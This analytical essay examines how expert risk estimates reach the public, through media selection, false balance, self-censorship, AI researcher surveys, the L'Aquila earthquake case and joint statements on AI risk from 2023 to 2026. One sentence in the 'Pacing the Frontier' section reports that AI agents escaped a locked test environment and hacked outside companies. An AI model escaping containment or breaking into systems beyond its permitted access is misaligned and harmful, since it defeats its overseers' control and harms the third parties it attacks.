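Researchers studying AI warnings have mostly tested whether alarming messages work, and have rarely studied how people combine conflicting ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

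The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rose by only 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. These increases are small, given that people read five alarming headlines in a row with no reassuring ones among them.

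Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10, which just missed significance after correction. In the third, they raised it by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones. These results all concern beliefs; the first two experiments also measured responses to a petition for responsible AI development or support for AI regulation, but the main article does not report those results.

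*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by staff at campaign, communications and policy organisations, comes closer to measuring political action. It tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper attributes this weak response to the subject, which reminds people of death and is unlike anything they have experienced. An expert who exaggerated the chance of extinction to overcome this indifference would change neither of these things and might make people even more reluctant to listen.

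No experiment on AI yet seems to vary how many experts endorse a warning or how far their estimates differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though, reports a March 2026 survey at Harvard University of 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterward. The share who agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority was already 93 percent, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96 percent.

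Newcomers' estimates moved most. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. This resembles the difference between Viscusi's respondents, who had no opinion of their own and leaned towards the higher figure, and Cameron's students, who fell back on their prior beliefs when forecasts conflicted. But the audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried from the start. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people followed the most alarming speaker or found the arguments for concern more convincing.

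## Observation: whose estimates reach the public

In the experiments, a researcher chose which estimates people saw. In ordinary life, editors and universities make many of those choices, and many experts decide not to speak. A listener can therefore give equal weight to everyone she hears and still be misled about the field. Suppose that one of the twenty scientists who privately believe 5 percent tells the newspapers 30, and that only three of the other nineteen ever give interviews. The estimates the public hears then average 11.25 percent, although the average over the whole field would be 6.25.

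### Whom journalists choose

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains the best-known evidence that famous experts can be worse judges than obscure ones. He collected probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and checked them against events, often years later. The experts whom the media consulted most were less accurate than their little-known colleagues. Tetlock attributes this to how they think. Those he calls hedgehogs interpret most events through one big idea, while foxes draw on many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Hedgehogs make good television guests because they give definite answers, but they tend to be overconfident.

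Overconfident experts can play down a risk as well as exaggerate it, though, and a hedgehog who calls a disaster impossible is as quotable as one who calls it inevitable. If reporters favour hedgehogs, the public will hear more from both ends of a field than from its middle, and the message may overstate or understate the risk depending on which hedgehogs the field contains. The correlation also doesn't show whether journalists seek out overconfident people or whether people become overconfident because they are regularly asked for their opinion.

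Science journalists also seem to prefer researchers who are easy to reach, at ease with the media and willing to say something pointed. Bucchi and Schäfer (2025), in *Tensions in the public communication by scientists and scientific institutions*, describe reporters who bypass university press offices and go straight to such researchers. Universities would rather put forward people who know the topic and are loyal to the institution, and some require approval before researchers speak to the press. In March 2021 the University of Bern told its staff to discuss complex scientific questions in publications and at conferences instead of on social media. The essay doesn't measure these patterns, but it suggests a further problem. The boldest members of a field probably don't follow rules like Bern's, so the rules restrain only the researchers who do.

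An interview can also produce an extreme statement that nobody planned. Robert Booy, an infectious-diseases paediatrician at the University of Sydney, once took a reporter's call at the side of a road and said that people could have a vaccine or "go to heaven early". He later regretted being rushed and glib, according to a 2021 Nature report reproduced by Asia Research News. A reader who saw only that line would have received a starker message than he would have chosen to give. His remark is not an example of the unilateralist's curse, however, because he had not considered whether an overstatement would do good.

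### Climate scientists and contrarians

The largest comparison of media attention and scientific standing concerns people who play down a danger. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with the 386 most-cited scientists in a collection of about 200,000 research articles on climate change, and counted how many of roughly 100,000 English-language media articles mentioned each person.

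Only 224 of the contrarians had published any research in the collection. Compared with these contrarians, the 224 most-cited scientists had published almost four times as many articles and received more than seven times as many citations. The table shows how many media articles mentioned members of each group.

| People compared | Outlets | Articles mentioning contrarians | Articles mentioning scientists |
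|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The contrarians' 49 percent lead in the first row comes mostly from blogs and smaller websites, and from politicians, business people and others who had published no research. When only published researchers are compared, the lead shrinks to about 5 percent (the paper's stated figure is 1 percent, but its own counts give 5). In mainstream outlets, the published scientists were 38 percent ahead, though this was far smaller than their lead in citations.

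Petersen and colleagues' choice of the two groups may make the contrarians look more favoured than they were. They took the contrarians from speakers at the Heartland Institute's climate conferences, lead authors of a contrarian report, and people profiled by DeSmog, a project that documents climate disinformation. People get onto such lists by taking part in public argument, whereas the scientists qualified by being cited. Petersen and colleagues later published an *Addendum* (2020) to clarify these choices. A mention is also not an endorsement, since a journalist may name a contrarian to refute him. And the equal numbers in the second row don't show that half of the experts in mainstream climate coverage were contrarians, because many other scientists appear in the press.

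Attention was also very uneven within each group. Scientists appeared in 57.5 articles on average, but the median was only 5, so half of the world's most-cited climate scientists were nearly absent from the news. The most visible people on either side appeared in more than a thousand articles. If so many leading scientists rarely appear in the press, the number of experts who can shift the public message is probably small. That weakens the curse, as noted in the first section, but it makes the public depend heavily on who those few experts are.

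Petersen and colleagues suspect that mainstream reporters gave contrarians so much space because they were trying to be balanced. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff had looked for such balancing directly in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They read 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Another 35 percent presented both views but stressed the human contribution.

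Critics call such coverage *false balance* when far more experts hold one view than the other. Petersen and colleagues cite research estimating that 2 to 3 percent of climate scientists are unconvinced. If an article gives half its space to a view that 3 percent of a field holds, each dissenter receives about 32 times as much space as each member of the majority. Scientists agreed less in 1988 than they do now, so some of the earlier articles were fairer than this figure implies.

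Balanced reporting gives extra influence to the rarer view. In this debate it favoured the reassuring side, because most scientists were worried, but it would favour alarm in a field where most experts were calm. A reporter who interviews one expert from each side may not know which view is rarer.

### Experts who stop speaking

Experts also withdraw from public debate, partly because of hostility. Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19. More than two-thirds reported bad experiences as a result, 22 percent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 percent had received death threats. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to give further interviews. Yet 85 percent described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive.

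Nature approached scientists who had already commented in public, so its survey left out the experts who matter most here, those who had stayed silent from the start. Scientists with bad experiences may also have been more willing to reply. A statistician who had answered the survey warned about the limits of its figures, but still found it very plausible that attacks deter scientists from speaking. He was quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists. The centre had seen similar reluctance when it invited more than twenty scientists to a briefing on the origins of the Covid-19 virus and they all declined.

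Better numbers are scarce. In *Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated*, a review of the international literature, Mede (2026) estimates that 30 to 45 percent of academics have experienced backlash, and 50 to 80 percent of scientists with media exposure. In *Scholars Under Attack* (2026), Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues caution that researchers define hostility in many different ways and that the evidence is hardly enough to tell whether attacks are increasing.

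Whether withdrawal distorts the public message depends on who withdraws. If experts fall silent regardless of what they believe, the public hears from fewer experts but still gets a fair sample of their views. Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 university communications staff in nine countries who had direct or indirect experience of backlash. All of them knew of or suspected self-censorship by scientists, though it was seldom total or permanent. Several had noticed that the most visible scientists were those willing to put up with sustained hostility. One interviewee described a researcher who announced he would stop working on Covid but was soon writing opinion pieces again.

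An expert who thinks the public is making a terrible mistake has more reason to endure abuse than one who finds the question merely interesting. People with strong convictions at both ends would then keep speaking while those in the middle went quiet. Some experts, though, can endure abuse whatever their estimates, because they have thick skins or employers who protect them. In the debate over the origins of Covid, abuse was directed at both Danielle Anderson, a virologist who had disputed an article suggesting a laboratory leak, and Alina Chan, who worked on the idea that the virus had come from a research site. Anderson now declines most interviews.

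Fear can also silence one side more than the other. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true were more likely to censor themselves about it, while colleagues with more socially acceptable beliefs felt freer to speak. Anyone who judged the field's opinion by its members' public statements would therefore underestimate support for the taboo view. The taboo view varies by field. In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, a researcher recalls colleagues who decided to say nothing about forestry on Twitter because they received only negative responses.

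The five experts in the theory section had credences of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent. If the middle three stop speaking, the average stated credence rises from 25 to 30 percent, and the median rises from 20 to 30. If only the most alarmed expert stops, the average falls to about 19 percent and the median to 17.5. The median rule gave none of the five a reason to misstate their credence, but it doesn't correct for experts who say nothing. A confidential survey can recover some of the missing estimates if the quiet experts answer it.

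### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI is a useful test because researchers have repeatedly asked the field at large the same kind of question, while a few famous people have given the press their own numbers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Half gave at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

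In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 percent. A journalist could truthfully quote one of these people as either hopeful or afraid of extinction.

The figures also give a rough idea of how widely AI researchers disagree. If their credences form a bell curve in log-odds centered on 5 percent, and 38 percent of them are at 10 percent or above, the standard deviation is about 2.4, far wider than the 1 assumed in the earlier illustration. The highest of twenty randomly chosen researchers would typically say about 84 percent, and the lowest about 0.05 percent. The mean across the whole field would be 16 percent, about three times the median. These numbers are approximate because people tend to answer in round numbers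 and the two figures may come from differently worded questions. Still, they suggest that a newspaper following the most alarmed of any twenty AI researchers would typically report that doom is very likely.

The most widely reported numbers are much lower. Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk up to 20, and Dario Amodei 25. These are two to five times the survey's median, but a large minority or even half of the respondents also gave answers of 10 percent or more. The three men's estimates therefore fall in the more worried half of the field, far from its extreme. They also fall on both sides of the rough average of 16 percent, so a reader who adopted them would overestimate the typical researcher's concern but would not be far from the mean.

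This counts against the simplest form of the claim that the most extreme voice sets the message. More extreme voices do reach the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a bestselling book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, everyone will die, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, has for years dismissed such fears altogether. But the news may be leaving out moderately low estimates. A researcher who thinks the chance is 2 percent offers neither a frightening headline nor a flat denial, and surveys suggest there are many such researchers.

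Forecasters in a structured tournament gave lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a panel questioned in May and June 2026 about a much less drastic outcome, an AI-related event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimates were 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters.

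| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | Event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
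| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | Event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 70% |
| Hinton | AI apocalypse | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things going very badly | 25% |

The headline "experts see a 62 percent chance of an AI disaster" would describe the panel's estimate accurately but badly mislead anyone who took "disaster" to mean extinction. A report can also mislead by omitting a forecast's condition. The median expert on the 2026 panel expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian. Without that condition, a fairly calm forecast would seem alarming, even though no expert had overstated anything.

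### What the comparison leaves open

The survey doesn't show whether Hinton and Amodei exaggerate, because it compares their figures with their colleagues', not with what the two men themselves believe. Hinton's best-known figure is well below the one he reached on his own, before he took other people's opinions into account.

The surveys may not represent the field either. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and roughly one in seven took part. If half of those who answered gave 5 percent or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. Such a large gap is very unlikely, but people who worry about AI may well have been more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American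 that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, for instance by asking respondents to assume that machines had surpassed humans. AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Both may have a point, since careful sampling cannot make everyone answer, and a question about the effects of very capable AI has to assume that such AI exists.

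The 2023 answers are also older than some of the press figures, which are from 2026. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, and researchers' credences may have changed a good deal, so the difference in dates could explain part of the gap between the answers and the press figures.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the public message, meaning what people think experts believe. Pollsters have measured this for climate change, but no published poll appears to have asked the public what chance of extinction AI researchers have in mind. Pew Research Center asked people only for their own views of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the AI experts it questioned expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. The public's greater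 pessimism is what one would expect if people mostly heard the more worried half of the field, but many other things could explain it, such as fear for their jobs or distrust of technology companies.

### L'Aquila, 2009

The reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake is the best-documented case of one person's statement standing in for the view of a group of experts. By late March 2009, small tremors had shaken the city, in central Italy, for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas with homemade detectors, was warning of a larger earthquake. Seismologists do not regard radon as a reliable sign, and one of his alarms, for the nearby town of Sulmona, had proved false. On 30 March, a stronger tremor of about magnitude 4 frightened residents further.

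Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent the national commission on major risks to L'Aquila the next day. In a telephone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down. The experts talked for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi considered a large earthquake unlikely in the near future but said nobody could rule it out completely.

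In a television interview before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that people could relax over a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely in this way. The scientists on the commission did not publicly correct him, and few residents learned of Boschi's reservation before the earthquake.

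A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Some bereaved relatives later testified that their families used to spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but had stayed inside after one late the previous evening because the authorities had told them not to worry.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving people false reassurance, but many foreign newspapers reported that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later. Bucchi and Schäfer mention L'Aquila as a case in which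 the law held scientists accountable for reassurances, which describes the first verdict better than the final one.

The case resembles a spoiler case, in which one person's reassurance cancels a warning that needs everyone's cooperation. One man, probably wanting to prevent panic, gave the public a more comforting account than the experts gave one another. He needed no one else's agreement for his words to become the public message.

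In other ways it fits the curse poorly. De Bernardinis was a senior official, not one of many equals who each decided whether to speak. His department had arranged the meeting to reassure the public, so any other spokesperson it chose might have said much the same. If he believed what he said about the release of energy, he was passing on a scientific mistake rather than softening the message. He was also partly responding to Giuliani, whose warnings were the most extreme in the city and had already alarmed people. Officials who fear one exaggerated warning may answer it with an equally exaggerated reassurance, and then residents hear two extremes and almost nothing of what the seismologists think.

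The principle of conformity, under which people should be slower to act alone, would have helped if it had led De Bernardinis to wait an hour and listen to the experts before giving his interview. But it could equally have kept the experts quiet afterwards, since a scientist who contradicted the department on television that evening would have been acting alone.

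## Case histories: joint statements on AI risk

Experts who are reluctant to contradict an official or a colleague alone can sign a joint statement. AI researchers had some reason to prefer this. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. If he is right, the public heard too little from worried researchers, and the few willing to speak alone got most of the attention.

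### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large dangers, published an open letter. In it, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged AI laboratories to adopt a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Elon Musk signed, but few people at the leading AI companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

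Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason, writing in Time that month that the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, and he predicted that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry about that, she couldn't suppress her laughter. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, described the scene and asked why more experts weren't weighing in.

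Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. Its 22-word text declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. By the day of publication, more than 350 people had signed, among them Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the Center verified signatures by email or personal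 contact, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, and doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two further aims. The statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to create *common knowledge*, so that worried experts would know about one another and know that the others knew. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

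Because the new statement left things out, it drew signers who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman. The omissions may also have helped with the White House. When a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she said the country must mitigate AI's risks before it can seize its opportunities. But the heads of three AI companies had met the president and vice president in the two months since the pause letter, which may also explain her answer.

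### What the signers had agreed to

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can honestly sign such a sentence. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of losing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to make the risk a global priority. An expert who puts the chance at 50 percent, for an expected toll of four billion, can honestly sign it too. The sentence shows that they share a priority but hides that one thinks extinction is fifty times as likely as the other does. In 2006 the philosopher John Beatty wrote about this problem, which he called *masking disagreement*.

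In 2023 the disagreement was wider still, because at least one signer did not think AI could cause human extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement was published. He had read it as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously but not panic over. The New York Times ran a headline about industry leaders warning of a "risk of extinction", and the BBC ran one about experts warning that AI could lead to extinction. After seeing the headlines, Schneier admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

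He had neither exaggerated nor softened his views, yet his name helped to spread a public message that he rejects. The Center's own publicity made this more likely. Its press release headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on scale with nuclear war", although the signers had compared the priority the dangers deserve, not their size.

Readers could also assume that the signers had a distant timeline in mind. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) supposed that most signers thought runaway AI was still a way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. They concluded that existing harms should come first, and they distrusted company leaders whose proposed regulations might cement those companies' power. Schneier agreed with them about the timing. But the three writers' view of the signers was a guess about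 several hundred people, and nobody could check it against the statement, which gives no date.

### As strong as the most cautious signer allows

Suppose the twenty honest experts from the theory section, whose median credence is 10 percent and whose lowest is typically 1.7 percent, want to publish a number. If all twenty must agree with the statement, the strongest one they can publish is that the chance of catastrophe is at least about 1.7 percent. If a majority is enough, they can say at least 10 percent.

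Requiring unanimity is meant to keep the most alarmed expert from speaking for everyone, but it lets any signer block the text, so the least alarmed expert ends up setting the message. The more signers the organisers want, the weaker the text becomes. The lowest of two thousand such credences is typically about 0.4 percent.

Organisers rarely insist that everyone sign, though. They can write a stronger statement and accept that more cautious experts won't sign it. The table shows how many people in a field of 2,000, with the same spread of credences, could honestly sign statements of different strengths.

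| Text: "The chance of catastrophe is at least ..." | Share of the field able to sign | Signatures from 2,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 28 |
| 30% | 8.9% | 177 |
| 10% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 77% | 1,545 |
| 1% | 99% | 1,984 |

A letter with 177 expert signatures would make the news, and readers might well take it for the view of the field, even though nine in ten of the field's members think 30 percent is too high. In a field of 20,000 with the same distribution of opinions, even the 50 percent text could attract 280 signatures, not many fewer than the extinction statement had at its launch. So a joint statement's position depends on how many refusals its organisers will tolerate, and the format doesn't inherently favour either end of a field. Readers see who signed but aren't told how many people refused.

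Vague wording spares the organisers this choice, since people at 1 and at 50 percent can both sign. What they lose is the number.

### A prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute released a more specific text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

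*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists as signatories Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The list includes no head of a leading AI company. Three such heads had signed a joint statement in 2023, but it did not commit them to any specific action.

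Signers could still read this more definite text differently. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, announced that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The accompanying poll found that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else, including anyone undecided, as an opponent of the race. The more informative result was that 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

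The conditions in the text led the policy analyst Dean Ball to call the statement counterproductive and silly, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought any real policy along these lines would require a global authority with alarming powers, and that research could hardly go on under a rule of "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply called for never building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

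The 20-expert illustration leaves this out because it places everyone on one scale from calm to alarmed. With such a scale, a drafter would know which way to move the text to gain a signature. In practice, people object to different parts of a sentence for different reasons, and a clause that brings in one signer may drive off another. This is another reason to leave policies out. Tegmark replied to Ball that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had worked out the details, and Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

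### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that automated AI research would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

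The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 on the second (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, signed too. He explained that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

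The cautious signer's influence on the drafting is easier to see here than in 2023, because a critic went through the text clause by clause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, called the text "softpedaling" in comments that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers begin by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares considered this a strange way to report that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He also suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI systems that break out of secure environments, while some signers meant machines that replace humanity.

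Zvi agrees that this ambiguity was deliberate, and he defends it. Soares wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Zvi would have preferred that too, but he thinks many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it, and that the drafters said about as much as they could without losing people. As far as his post shows, he was not one of the drafters, so this is an informed guess about their trade-off, but it fits the range of views among the signers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while his colleague Vie McCoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

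Readers can compare the two because the organisers let signers attach comments, which the 2023 list does not show. Comments can reveal disagreement that a joint statement hides, but few signers left any. In a copy of the list that the user akrolsmir saved on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 70 of the 1,134 signers, or 6 percent, had comments.

### The people who did not sign

The four texts attracted very different numbers of signatures, and the longest lists are not the most informative.

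| Text | What the signers asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Over 1,000 at first, later over 33,700 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Over 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until it is safe and has public support | 71,390 by July 2026 |
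| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for a possible later slowdown | 1,134 at launch |

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which gives the later figure for the pause letter, describes all 33,700 signers as experts. They can't all have been, because anybody could sign the letter online. The total for the superintelligence statement includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety published only the names of people it considered notable enough, so more people wanted to sign its statement than the list shows.

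Even a list of genuine experts means little without the number who saw the text and declined to sign. For "Pacing the Frontier", the AI researcher Andrew Trask at least tried to estimate the share of employees who had signed, by comparing the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn. His figures, quoted by Zvi, were about 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind, or 4 percent overall. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, since many of the Google employees on the list work in other parts of the company.

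This doesn't mean that 96 percent of the staff disagreed. Some may never have seen the text, and others may have feared for their jobs. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers (267) asked to remain anonymous, so fear of exposure is a plausible reason for others not to sign. The share of employees who agree could be anywhere from 4 percent to nearly all of them, judging by the signatures alone. According to Zvi, senior people were much more likely to sign. They may know more or have less to lose, or the organisers may have approached them first.

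Organisers could fix much of this with little effort by sending the text to a defined group and publishing how many agreed, refused and did not reply. "We asked 2,000 specialists, and 1,100 agreed, 300 refused and 600 did not reply" is less stirring than a list of famous names, but readers can see from it where the field stands. Publishing these counts would also protect a field from being misrepresented by signers like the 177 in the earlier example. However, organisers would have to commit to publishing the refusals before they knew how many there would be, and those with a weak case have good reason not to.

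### Anyone can start a letter

A joint statement takes the decision away from the boldest individual expert, but someone still has to decide to write it, so the unilateralist's curse can recur among potential organisers. Suppose that ten people could each organise the same harmful letter, and that each has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would do no harm. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 82 percent.

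The pause letter may be an example. Zvi declined to sign it because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad at the time that it existed, which he now calls a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the better statement that followed in May. He says opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. This one advocate's judgment is hard to test. A strong demand can also make a milder one look reasonable, and the May statement might have received less attention without the pause letter.

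Collecting signatures restrains organisers to some degree. They have to show the text to other people, hear objections and see some people refuse, which is close to what the principle of conformity recommends. If nobody will sign, they have to give up. But the restraint weakens as the field grows, because in a large field a statement that only one expert in a hundred believes can usually still collect a few hundred signatures.

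Joint letters had become frequent by the summer of 2026. On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published a warning about the economic effects of advanced AI, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes another letter from that month, in which the signers defended the tradition of learning from and building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it, and published its own position on openly released models three days later. "Pacing the Frontier" also came out that month. An audience that has to combine several joint statements has the same problem as one that has to combine the views of several experts, and it may remember the most alarming statement just as readily.

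### What changed after May 2023

If the extinction statement worked as a remedy, it should have changed what the public heard, and individual experts should have moved closer to the joint text. There is a little evidence on both points.

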